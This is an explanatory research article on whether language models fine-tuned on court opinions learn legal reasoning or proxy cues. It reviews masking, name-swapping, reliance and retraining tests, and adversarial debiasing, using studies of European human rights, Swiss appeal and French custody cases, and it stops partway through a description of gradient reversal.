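# Do language models fine-tuned on court opinions learn legal reasoning or proxy cues?

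## How models are trained on court opinions, and how to tell a reason from a proxy

A court opinion is a court's written decision, including the parties, the facts, the reasoning and the result. Courts publish opinions in very large numbers, and over the past decade researchers have used them to train language models to label each one, such as by whether a state violated someone's rights, whether an employee won a claim, or which area of law the case belongs to. When the label is the outcome, researchers call the task legal judgment prediction.

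These models often score well. A model that does may have learned which facts, rules and arguments support a label, or it may have learned that certain names, citations, stock phrases or layouts go with that label in its training data. Features like these are proxy cues, which predict the label in the dataset but are not a legal reason for it. The score looks the same either way, so researchers need experiments to find out which a model has learned. Most of those experiments use small models fine-tuned on one narrow task. Some use large general-purpose models that only receive written instructions, and a finding about one kind doesn't automatically hold for the other.

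### The parts of an opinion

Opinions differ from court to court, but most have the same recognisable parts, and each part can supply its own cues.

| Part | What it holds | A proxy cue it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | Names of the parties and the court, docket number, often the judges | A party, country or judge that often goes with one label |
| Procedural history | Which courts heard the case before, and what they did | A route through the courts that is typical of one label |
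| Facts | What happened between the parties | Place names, nationality, a stock opening sentence, sheer length |
| Citations | Statutes and earlier cases | A much-cited case that marks the topic or the usual winner |
| Reasoning | How the court applies the law to the facts | Phrases that judges favour on the way to a particular result |
| Result | The order of the court | The label itself, in words |

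Researchers commonly delete the result before training, and often the reasoning too, but the facts that remain can still contain cues to the outcome. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. The court's staff draft the facts section while a case is running but finalise it only after the court has decided, so the outcome can influence how they describe the facts. The study found that the identity of the accused state, the length of the fact statement and even the paragraph numbers were "statistically predictive but legally irrelevant". Length is predictive because a complaint that the court throws out early needs fewer facts. A more blatant problem is outcome leakage, where the input includes words that reveal the result because the judge wrote them after reaching it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria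 and colleagues (2026) examine this in UK employment tribunal decisions in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*.

### From labelled opinions to a score

Training starts from a pretrained model. The usual choices are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and LegalBERT, a version for legal text. Both have already picked up general patterns of language by filling in missing words in a large body of writing. Fine-tuning is the further training of such a model on labelled examples of one task. It goes roughly like this:

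1. Researchers gather opinions with known labels and split them into a training set, a smaller validation set and a test set that stays out of training altogether.
2. Software breaks each text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns them into one list of numbers that stands for the whole text.
3. A small added layer converts that list into a score for each possible label. The highest score is the prediction.
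4. The training program compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the model's internal weights so that the correct label would score slightly higher next time. It passes through the training set several times.
5. The researchers keep the version that did best on the validation set and run it on the held-out test set.

BERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time, and most opinions are longer. Santosh and colleagues therefore filled each 512-token packet with as many whole sentences as would fit, ran LegalBERT on each packet, and used another network to combine the packets into one representation of the document.

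The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test opinions with the right prediction. Many legal studies prefer macro-F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. For each class, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that it finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

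and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. The difference matters when classes are unequal. In the employment tribunal data of Watson and colleagues, claimants lose 48.8% of claims and win 39.5%, and the remaining 11.7% end some other way. A model that answered "loss" every time would have an accuracy of about 49% on that mix and a macro-F1 of only about 22.

A high score on held-out opinions rules out plain memorising of the training set, but it doesn't rule out proxy cues, because a random split leaves the same drafting habits, frequent litigants and clerks in both sets. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners.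 The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was what mattered, and fine-tuning on opinions likewise doesn't penalise a proxy cue that predicts the right answer.

A larger dataset from the same source has the same defect. Splitting the data by date, as Santosh and colleagues did with one of their datasets, helps only to the extent that the court's habits changed between the training and test periods. Data from a different source often provides a better test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely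 from that hospital's pneumonia rate. A model trained on court opinions could similarly identify the respondent state and predict the outcome from that state's record of violations.

### Shortcut learning and argument-level learning

Shortcut learning is reaching a high score by relying on proxy cues instead of the ability the task is meant to measure. Psychologists had long called this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's body language. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped it with several related ideas, such as dataset bias, under the term "shortcut learning". Trevor Bench-Capon had encountered the same problem in law in 1993, using small neural networks and invented welfare claims.

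Bench-Capon's experiment is still one of the cleanest, because the correct rule was known in full. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) describes and replicates it. A pensioner qualified for a benefit only by meeting six conditions, including an age threshold that differed for men and women and a limit on the distance to a hospital that reversed between inpatients and outpatients. The networks scored above 98% without properly learning either of those two conditions. Ineligible people in the data failed about four conditions each on average, so checking only four of the six nearly always turned up a failure, and four conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly. To test whether the networks had learned a given condition, Bench-Capon built cases in which all the others were sure to hold, and Steging and colleagues made such dedicated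 test sets the core of their method. These networks worked on tables of invented data and were not language models reading opinions, but a language model could also get nearly every case right without learning a third of the conditions in the law.

Argument-level learning is a workable standard for whether a model has learned the law. It means that the model's predictions change when legally material facts, rules or arguments change, and stay the same when only immaterial details change. Both requirements are necessary, because a classifier that gives every case the same answer would meet the second and still be useless. Editing a material fact tests the first requirement, and masking or swapping a name tests the second.

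This definition is based on behaviour, so anyone who can run the model can test it, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the model. Testers can only try so many edits, and the model may rely on a cue that nobody thought to vary. Geirhos and colleagues recall laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour but were actually smelling the paint. Adapting a rule from animal psychology, they advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. That is a sensible default, but it only puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model has the ability. It isn't evidence that any particular model uses a shortcut.

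Researchers can, to a degree, trace how a model uses a proxy internally. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names in film reviews as a cue whose effect could be controlled, and traced that effect to particular attention heads, the components of a language model that draw information from one token to another. Those heads attended to the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the complete review. A drop in score after masking could have shown that the name mattered, but not that the decision came early or which components to switch off.

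### When a name is more than a proxy

A party's name can be close to a legal reason for one label and a proxy for another. US federal prosecutions carry captions such as "United States v. Smith" because the federal government is the party that prosecutes. If the label is "criminal case", the words "United States v." are close to a legal ground for it, although an imperfect one, since the government also appears in civil suits. If the label is whether an appeal succeeds, the model may use the same words only because the government wins most appeals in the dataset, which would make them a proxy.

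The identity of the court can also be legally relevant, because it can determine which precedents bind, what the court has power to decide and how far it must defer to the judges below. Santosh and colleagues reasonably treat the accused state in a human rights case as a distraction, since a judge should not base a finding of violation on which government is accused. But they also note that certain fact patterns, such as prison overcrowding, are specific to particular states. The state's name then correlates with a legally relevant fact, but it still isn't the reason for finding a violation, and a careful reader would look for the overcrowding in the facts.

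The judge's identity is the hardest cue to classify as a reason or a proxy. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, collected 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. A large language model extracted the features of each case, and conventional classifiers, not a fine-tuned language model, predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Classifiers trained on a single judge's rulings reached F1 scores as high as 92.85%, against 82.63% for a general classifier trained on 20 to 100 times as much data. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because courts chose the mother in 67.3% of all the rulings, and a judge who nearly always does so is easy to predict. Zambrano also picked custody because French law gives judges unusual freedom there. Still, who hears the case quite plausibly affects who wins, and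 nobody would accept that as a legal reason. The judge's name is therefore useful for forecasting a parent's case, but it should be left out when testing whether a model has learned custody law.

### Four tests

Suppose a court decided 100 human rights cases and found a violation in 40 of the 50 against State A and 10 of the 50 against State B. A rule that predicts a violation in every case against State A and no violation in every case against State B gets 80 cases right. Another rule uses only the facts of each case and also gets 80 right.

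| Correct out of 100 | Names intact | Names masked | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Violation if State A" | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Reads only the facts | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The name rule predicts a violation for State A and no violation for State B, so it correctly classifies the 40 violations by State A and the 40 non-violations by State B. Masking replaces chosen words, here the states' names, with a neutral tag. The name rule then gives every case the same answer, and because exactly half of the 100 cases are violations, it gets 50 right. Swapping the names instead makes the rule predict "no violation" for the real State A cases and "violation" for the real State B cases, so it gets 10 of each right.

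A cue-only baseline is a simple rule or model that uses only the suspected cue. The name rule here is already such a baseline, and its score of 80 shows that the names are enough to reach that score. But a score of 80 doesn't show whether a given model uses the names, because the fact-reading rule also scores 80.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, ran a baseline of this type on everyday arguments, using a fine-tuned BERT. Each item gave a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, and the model had to choose the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. The best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, and it still reached 71%. The word "not" partly explains this result. When it appeared in only one of the two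 assumptions, choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time.

The reliance test trains a model on the full text, removes the cue only at test time, and measures how far the score falls. In the example, a model that uses the name rule loses 30 points, while one that uses the fact rule loses none. The retraining test removes the cue before training and measures how well a new model does without it. A new model trained on the masked cases can't learn from names, but it can score 80 if it is able to learn the rule about the facts. The retraining test would then show no loss, even if the original model had learned only names.

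The two results are compatible because the reliance test measures what one particular model uses, while the retraining test measures what a model can learn from the remaining text. Watson and colleagues use the term sufficiency for the cue-only baseline, reliance for removal at test time, and recoverability for retraining. Someone about to deploy an existing model needs to know about its reliance, which a good retraining result doesn't show. Recoverability matters when deciding whether a dataset is worth cleaning and reusing.

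A model retrained without the country's name may still rely on other cues to the country, because an opinion against State A will usually mention its cities, ministries and courts too. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men, where removing applicants' names would not have helped because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Overlapping cues can also make a reliance test understate how much a model relies on them. If the model has learned both the country's name and its capital, masking only the name may barely change the score.

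### Why removal at test time can mislead

Masking can also make a model's reliance on names look larger than it is. Ordinary opinions don't have neutral tags in place of the parties' names, so a model trained on them may do worse simply because the masked text is unfamiliar. If its score drops from 80 to 65 when the names are masked, it may have been using the names in some cases, or it may have been using the facts all along and the tags disrupted its predictions.

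Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels at test time, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures blanked in the same way scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held enough information for most of the original performance, so missing information alone can't explain the fall. Text differs from pixels, and masking a few names disturbs an opinion far less, so the size of this gap shouldn't be carried over to opinions. But a gap also appeared in the human rights cases, where removing the paragraph numbers at test time lowered a fine-tuned LegalBERT model's macro-F1 by about 30 points, while a model retrained without them lost nothing.

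Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a text version of the argument. They imagine fine-tuning a BERT model to classify single words as positive or negative, then replacing each word with BERT's mask token. Every input is now identical and none resembles the training data, so the answer depends largely on the model's starting state and settings. They also defend the reliance test on the ground that, for one fixed model, replacing the word is certainly what changed the prediction. This seems right, though it leaves open whether the change reflects anything the model learned from the data. Their remedy is to train the model partly on inputs with most tokens removed, so that gaps are familiar by test time. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six text datasets. For opinions,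 the equivalent would be to mask names in some of the training cases.

Swapping one real name for another also avoids much of the difficulty, because the text still looks like an opinion but the name now points towards the wrong answer. Confusion alone would tend to move a model's score towards chance, so a score reliably below chance, like the 20 out of 100 above, would mean the model is following the name.

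Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a general form of this test. In one setting, they added the word "honestly" to short texts with four emotion labels, never in the neutral texts and always in the excited ones, then reversed the pattern at test time. A fine-tuned BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, worse than random guessing among the four labels. The cue was artificial and about as strong as a cue can be, so the result is evidence of how far a model may follow a cue, but little evidence of how often models follow party names. Larger Llama models did not reliably do better, but those tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

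Niven and Kao also ran a test close to a swap. They added a copy of each test argument with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct and meant that each cue word appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53%, and its average fell to 50%. Together with the 71% from the assumptions alone, this is strong evidence that the original score came from cues, and more convincing than either result by itself.

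Clean swaps are harder to make in court opinions. If the caption changes from State A to State B but the facts still describe a police station in State A's capital, the text contradicts itself, and a model whose prediction stays the same may be relying on the capital. A thorough swap also has to change the nationality, cities and institutions, and at some point these changes alter legally relevant facts.

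## Party, country and judge names in European human rights cases

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. The defendant is always a state, so every case has a country in its title. A single judge first decides whether a complaint is admissible. Admissible complaints go to a chamber of seven judges or, in exceptional cases, to a Grand Chamber of 17. The court publishes its judgments online in a fairly fixed format, which makes them convenient for research on predicting outcomes.

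Much of that research uses a dataset of about 11,500 cases released with *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019). Each case includes the facts and any Convention articles that the court found the state had violated. The 7,100 training cases and 1,380 validation cases date from 1959 to 2013, and the 2,998 test cases from 2014 to 2018. The court found a violation in half of the training cases and in 66% of the test cases; the test figure is roughly the rate in the court's database. In the simplest task, the model reads the facts and predicts whether the court found any violation.

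### Masking names before training

Chalkidis and colleagues had some reason to suspect that their models used names. One of the models, a hierarchical attention network (HAN), is a neural network that gives each word and each fact a weight. In a case in which police officers had beaten a man for several hours, it gave high weights to "concussion" and "bruises", but also to "Kharkiv", the Ukrainian city, and to the names of its police station and prosecutor's office.

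To test for this, they used name-recognition software on the whole dataset and replaced each name it found with a tag for its type, so "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION". They then trained and tested new models on masked cases. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Names intact | Names masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline (counts words and phrases) | 71.8 | 70.9 | −0.9 |
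| BiGRU (neural network that reads the facts as one sequence) | 79.5 | 78.9 | −0.6 |
| HAN | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 82.0 | 80.1 | −1.9 |

Hierarchical BERT is the only fine-tuned language model in the table. It reads each fact with BERT and then combines the facts. Ordinary BERT, which read only the first 512 tokens, did worse than a coin toss, so its results don't help show whether models rely on names.

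Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that most of the models did about as well without names, and that hierarchical BERT's larger drop in performance suggested bias. They tentatively attributed this to fine-tuning, which lets BERT adjust its representation of every word, including names, to the training cases, while the other two networks kept theirs fixed. The drop is probably more than noise, since hierarchical BERT's scores varied by only about a point between runs. But some of it may have another cause, because name-recognition software of this type usually tags dates and quantities too. If the masking removed those, the model also lost legally relevant facts, such as how long someone waited for a trial. The masking also left pronouns in place, so it was a weak test for gender bias, which Chalkidis and colleagues had wanted to cover.

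A more basic limitation is that the test retrained the models on masked text. The HAN that scored 80.2 was never given the word "Kharkiv", so its score doesn't show that the original HAN ignored city names. The score also doesn't show that the retrained models reasoned from the facts, because later work found that paragraph numbers and stock phrases in the same dataset also predict the outcome.

### Swapping court names in Swiss cases

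Testing whether a trained model uses a name requires changing the name without changing the model. Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) did this with lower-court names in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*. They used hierarchical BERT models fine-tuned to predict whether the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland would approve or dismiss an appeal. The full dataset has 85,000 cases in German, French and Italian, and the court dismissed more than three-quarters of them.

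Legal experts marked where the facts named the lower court. In 74 test cases, the researchers then replaced that name with the names of other lower courts (13 German, 9 French and 16 Italian). The paper says this produced 1,127 edited cases, but its counts by language add up to 1,054. The name took up about seven words in a text of about 350.

The swaps moved the models' confidence by 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points on average, depending on the model, the language and the direction of the change. They flipped between 0.12% and 4.92% of predictions in each direction. The most affected model was trained on all three languages and tested on Italian. The swaps flipped 4.92% of its predictions from approval to dismissal and 4.24% the other way, or about one in eleven altogether.

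That model scored 70.6 on Italian cases by macro-F1, the usual measure, compared with 65.3 for a multilingual model fine-tuned on Italian cases alone. But it was also more sensitive to a name that shouldn't matter. Among the swaps that moved predictions towards dismissal, the average shift was 6.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the other model.

This is direct evidence that the models rely on the name, since nothing else changed, although the effect was small in most cases. Some of the shift may have occurred because the new name contradicted the rest of the facts, as lower courts can differ in the kinds of dispute they hear. It would help to know how much the same models' predictions shift after an equally short edit to something plainly irrelevant, such as a street name. These are appeals within one country, so the numbers don't apply to country names in human rights cases.

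All of these models were small by current standards. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence about large models that only receive written instructions. It compared how well eight models, instructed this way, classified human rights cases across states, genders and age groups, and rated their fairness from 0 to 1, with 1 the fairest. Claude 4 scored 0.28 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.33, while three small Llama models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. This doesn't show that the larger models react to a country's name, because cases against different states also differ in their facts. The small models may look fair partly because they perform about equally badly for every group. All eight models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well behave differently.

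### Predicting later cases from earlier ones

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word or short phrase. It is simpler than a language model, and anyone can read its weights to see which words matter. They trained a separate classifier for each of nine Convention articles, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and left out the court's reasoning, the result and the judges' names.

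Average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranged from 61% for freedom of expression to 83% for freedom of assembly and for the right to an effective remedy. These figures come from cross-validation, which splits the cases into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The paper also reports an average accuracy of 74% on a separate test set, but that set contains only violations for eight of the articles and only non-violations for the ninth. The cross-validation figures are more informative because a classifier that always answered "violation" would score 100% on those eight articles in the separate test set.

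Place names had some of the strongest weights. In right-to-life cases, "Chechen Republic" pushed the prediction towards a violation and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" pushed it away from one. Neither name is a legal reason, but "Chechen Republic" may be a proxy for one, as a state's name can be for prison overcrowding. In one case the paper quotes, two women alleged that servicemen had killed their husbands in Chechnya and that the authorities had failed to investigate properly. A classifier that had learned the place name instead of facts like these would wrongly predict a violation in a Chechen case that the authorities had investigated thoroughly.

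Medvedeva and her co-authors also tested whether past cases predict later ones, using the three articles with the most data: the prohibition of torture, the right to a fair trial, and the right to private and family life.

| Training cases | Test cases | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of years | Random mix of years | 76% |
| Up to 2013 | 2014–2015 | 68% |
| Up to 2013 | 2016–2017 | 66% |
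| Up to 2005 | 2016–2017 | 58% |

The first three rows use the same amount of training data, so the drop of 8 to 10 points is a fair estimate of how much the random mix inflated accuracy. The last row is harder to interpret because stopping at 2005 also cut the training data by more than half. In that row, accuracy for private and family life was 46%, but with only 56 test cases this is indistinguishable from guessing.

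Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling attribute the decline to changes in society and the law, noting that private correspondence looks very different today from 40 years ago. That is plausible, but reliance on proxy cues would produce the same pattern. If the mix of countries before the court changes, or its staff adopt new phrasing, a classifier that relied on country or phrasing will get worse even if the law stays the same. The time split shows that some of what the classifier learned doesn't last, but it doesn't separate what the classifier learned about law from proxy cues.

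### How a judge's surname can predict the outcome

In their best-known experiment, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling gave the classifier the surnames of the judges who sat on each case and none of the case text. The input recorded only which of 185 judges were on the bench. The classifier's average accuracy was 65%.

| Convention article | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from surnames | Share of violations in the full database |
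|---|---|---|---|
| 2, life | 73% | 61% | 78% |
| 3, torture | 80% | 67% | 71% |
| 5, liberty | 71% | 67% | 79% |
| 6, fair trial | 80% | 68% | 87% |
| 8, private and family life | 72% | 59% | 70% |
| 10, expression | 61% | 56% | 74% |
| 11, assembly | 83% | 67% | 76% |
| 13, effective remedy | 83% | 73% | 88% |
| 14, discrimination | 75% | 66% | 45% |

The baseline for the two accuracy columns is 50%, because the researchers balanced the cases between violations and non-violations. The classifier using surnames beats guessing by 15 points, and the one using the text beats it by 25. The last column is approximate, since cases with both kinds of ruling count twice, but it gives the baseline for forecasting real cases. For the right to an effective remedy, always predicting a violation would be correct about 88% of the time. Neither classifier was built for that mix of cases, so their accuracy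 on it could be quite different from the figures in the table.

Medvedeva and her co-authors conclude that the judges in the chamber influence the decision "to a large extent". The experiment doesn't establish this, because a surname can predict the outcome even if the judge has no effect on it. The judge from the accused state always sits on the case, so a Polish judge's name makes it more likely that the case is against Poland. Judges serve for limited terms, so their names also indicate roughly when the court decided the case. Country and period together help predict the type of complaint, and some types nearly always succeed. Random cross-validation also helps the classifier, because the same judges can decide a series of similar cases that are then split between the training and test data.

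The judges' own views may also matter, but the experiment used only the chamber's final decision, not each judge's vote. A baseline that used only the country and the year would help separate these explanations. If it also reached about 65%, the surnames would add little.

It is easy to read too much into a judge's name, because balancing the training data can make a judge look harder on applicants than the full record does. In the paper's own example, from the data on effective remedies, chambers that included the Polish judge Lech Garlicki found 6 violations and 38 non-violations. To balance the data, the researchers had kept only about one in eleven violations and about four in five non-violations. Scaling both counts back up gives roughly 67 violations and 48 non-violations. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but his chambers probably found violations more often than the raw count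 suggests, though still less often than the court as a whole.

In discrimination cases, the classifier associated Judge Garlicki's name with violations, although his chambers had found 34 violations and 36 non-violations. This can happen because the weight on a judge's name also depends on who else was on the bench, so the weights don't rank judges by leniency.

### Forecasting a court and applying the law

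Zambrano argues that researchers are wrong to treat the judge as noise, because the judge's identity helps predict the result. The French custody rulings he studied allow a better test than surnames alone, since his models also had the facts of each case. If judges simply apply the law, one model trained on many judges should predict all of them equally well, but if judges differ, a model trained on one judge should predict that judge better than others.

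He trained a separate model for each of 13 judges with over 300 rulings, and a general model on everyone else's rulings. The fairest comparison is on the same judge's held-out rulings. With random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, the judge's own model scored higher than the general model for all 13 judges, by an average of about five points of macro-F1. With each of the two other methods he tried, it scored higher for 9 of the 13. The single-judge models also usually did worse on other judges' rulings than on their own judge's.

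This is fairly good evidence that something about the judge matters, but five points may be too high. Most of these judges sat in one city, so their models may have learned the habits of a local court. Each child also gets a separate ruling, so unless the split kept siblings together, a judge's own model may have trained on the ruling for a sibling of a child in its test set, an advantage the general model didn't have.

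Most of the model's predictive performance still came from the legal substance. When Zambrano removed what the parents had asked for and what the child wanted, the general random forest's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.61. French judges may rule only on what the parties request, so those requests, unlike the judge's identity, are legal reasons.

Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of identical cases, and one always rules for the applicant while the other never does. A model could predict every outcome from the judge's name alone, without any legal reasoning, but would be right only half the time if it had just the facts, however well it applied the law. Real judges are much less extreme, but where they differ, a model gains accuracy by learning their habits. This seems to have happened in asylum research by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, which Zambrano cites. Their model's F1 rose from 89.8% to 93.8%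 when they kept only the decisions of six judges with unusually high or low grant rates.

A model can therefore forecast rulings well and still be no help to someone asking what the law requires, who needs an answer that doesn't depend on which judges hear the case. Since 2019, French law has forbidden anyone to reuse judges' names to evaluate or predict their decisions, with penalties of up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced the names with random French words.

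A real forecast also has to use documents that exist before the judgment. *JURI SAYS*, a website by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, does this by predicting this court's decisions from case summaries published early in the proceedings. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that lawyers who rely on such predictions may base their strategy on something other than the legal merits. A lawyer might, for example, turn down a client with a strong complaint because similar applicants from the same country usually lose.

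## Paragraph numbers and stock phrases in the same human rights cases

Half of the 7,100 training cases in the 2019 dataset of human rights cases have the label "no violation", but in most of those the court rejected the complaint as inadmissible without deciding whether there had been a violation. In a 2022 study of this court, Santosh and colleagues found that inadmissible cases follow a different format, which small fine-tuned models can use to predict the label.

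### How inadmissible cases came to count as "no violation"

A complaint is inadmissible if it fails the court's formal or procedural criteria, for example because the applicant missed the deadline or did not try the domestic courts first. The court then does not examine the merits, so it does not decide whether the state broke the Convention. The dataset labels a case "no violation" whenever it lists no violated articles, so the label covers both inadmissible cases and cases that the court examined in full and decided for the state.

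Santosh and colleagues counted 2,608 inadmissible cases among the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation". Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, rechecked the labels and counted 2,612. The court had found no violation in only 652 of the 3,549 cases. The rest include cases in which the court did find a violation but used wording that a keyword search missed.

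The format differs because of how the court lays out its documents. A judgment in an admissible case begins with a section on procedure, which names the applicant and their lawyer and takes up the first few paragraph numbers. The facts come next, and the dataset includes only the facts. In an inadmissible case, the facts usually begin with the applicant's details, nearly always in a stock sentence giving name, nationality and legal representation. The paragraph numbers in the facts also start lower, because no numbered section comes before them.

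| Training cases | Violation | "No violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Share containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

(The prose of the 2022 study links "represented" with violations, but its own counts, shown here, go the other way and fit the explanation.)

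These cues are strong enough that predicting "no violation" whenever the word "represented" appears, and "violation" otherwise, would be correct in about three-quarters of the training cases.

The test set has the same defect. Namazov and colleagues count 631 inadmissible cases among its 1,024 "no violation" cases. Suppose a model recognised all 631 and predicted a violation in every other case. It would not distinguish violations from non-violations among the admissible cases, yet its macro-F1 on the 2,998 test cases would be 83.6, higher than the 82.0 of hierarchical BERT, the best model of 2019. Its precision and recall, averaged over the two classes, would be 91.7 and 80.8, close to the 90.4 and 79.3 that Chalkidis and colleagues reported for hierarchical BERT. A model could therefore reach the best published score on this task without learning anything about when a state breaks the Convention.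 This doesn't prove that hierarchical BERT was mainly detecting inadmissible cases, because other mixes of errors could produce similar averages.

### Removing the numbers before and after training

Santosh and colleagues ran both a reliance test and a retraining test on the paragraph numbers, using a fine-tuned LegalBERT.

| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| With paragraph numbers | With paragraph numbers | 81.23 |
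| With paragraph numbers | Without | 51.16 |
| Without | Without | 82.67 |

Random guessing scores about 49 on this test set, so the original model did barely better than chance without the paragraph numbers. Although the model scored 81 on the benchmark, it might have done about as poorly for a lawyer who typed in the facts of a new complaint, with no court numbering.

The retraining test alone would not have revealed this, because the last row describes a new model that could still use the formulaic sentence, the length of the text and the facts themselves. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the numbers made no difference, or even slightly hurt performance.

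The unfamiliar look of the text may explain some of the 30-point fall, but probably not most of it, since deleting paragraph numbers leaves every sentence readable and LegalBERT's pretraining included plenty of unnumbered prose. The model may also have associated missing numbers with "no violation", because some inadmissible cases are so short that they have none, but that would still be reliance on the numbering. A clearer test, which the study didn't include, would be to renumber the violation cases from 1 and the inadmissible ones from 6 and see whether the score falls well below chance.

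### The word "represented"

Models still used the formulaic sentence after the paragraph numbers were removed. When Santosh and colleagues inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction flipped to "no violation". A model that had learned legal arguments would not have changed its answer. The flip fits the word counts, since "represented" is four times as common in "no violation" cases. But Santosh and colleagues don't report how many cases they tried or what share flipped, so this is much weaker evidence than the paragraph-number result.

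The name masking that Chalkidis and colleagues used on this dataset would have left the word in place. Here is an invented opening: "The applicant, Ms Anna Nowak, is a Polish national represented by Mr Piotr Lis, a lawyer practising in Kraków." Masking replaces the names, the nationality and the city with tags. It leaves "national", "represented", "lawyer" and "practising", and makes the sentence even more uniform across cases. Masking may also have replaced some paragraph numbers, but the retrained models could have used the formulaic sentence instead, so it is unsurprising that their scores fell by two points at most.

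### Training a model to ignore the cues

Santosh and colleagues also tried to stop their models from using such cues. They had no ready-made list, so they first had to find the cues. They trained a small decision tree, which predicts the outcome from the answers to up to three yes-or-no questions about which words appear. They noted the words it used, deleted them from the texts, trained another tree and repeated the process. The first tree scored close to the BERT models, which suggests how simple the task can be.

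To keep rare words off the list, they filtered it by local mutual information:

LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log( p(t | y) / p(t) )

Here t is a word and y is a label. The logarithm is large when the word is much more common with that label than in general. The term p(t, y) measures how often the two occur together and keeps the score low for rare words.

A co-author who is a legal expert on this court then sorted the words into legally relevant and spurious. For predicting whether there was any violation, the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of these plainly come from boilerplate.

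The sorting is more debatable for the harder task of predicting which articles the state violated. The expert counted a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning on its own, and so classed "detained", "arrested" and "investigation" as spurious. Yet whether the police detained someone is a material fact in a case about the right to liberty. Discouraging a model from using these words may make it rely less on some facts it should use.

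The next step was adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect a cue and the main model learns to make it fail. The two have opposing objectives:

Detector for cue k: minimise L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

Main model: minimise L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

- x is the text of the facts, and F(x) is the list of numbers that the main model produces to represent it.
- C is the classifier that predicts the outcome from F(x), and y is the correct outcome.
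- Dₖ is the detector for cue k, and yₖ is the true value of that cue. One detector predicted the accused state, another the length of the text (in bands), and a third which of the spurious words appeared.
- L is the loss, which is larger the more wrong a prediction is.
- λₖ sets how heavily cue k counts against the main model.

The minus sign makes the training adversarial. The main model lowers its total by predicting the outcome well and by making the detectors perform badly. If a detector can predict from F(x) that the case is against Russia, training changes F to make that harder.

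A gradient reversal layer between F and the detectors lets both train at once. It does nothing while the model is making a prediction. During training, it multiplies the corrections passing back from the detectors to F by a negative number. The detectors learn normally, but the reversed corrections make F's output less useful to them.

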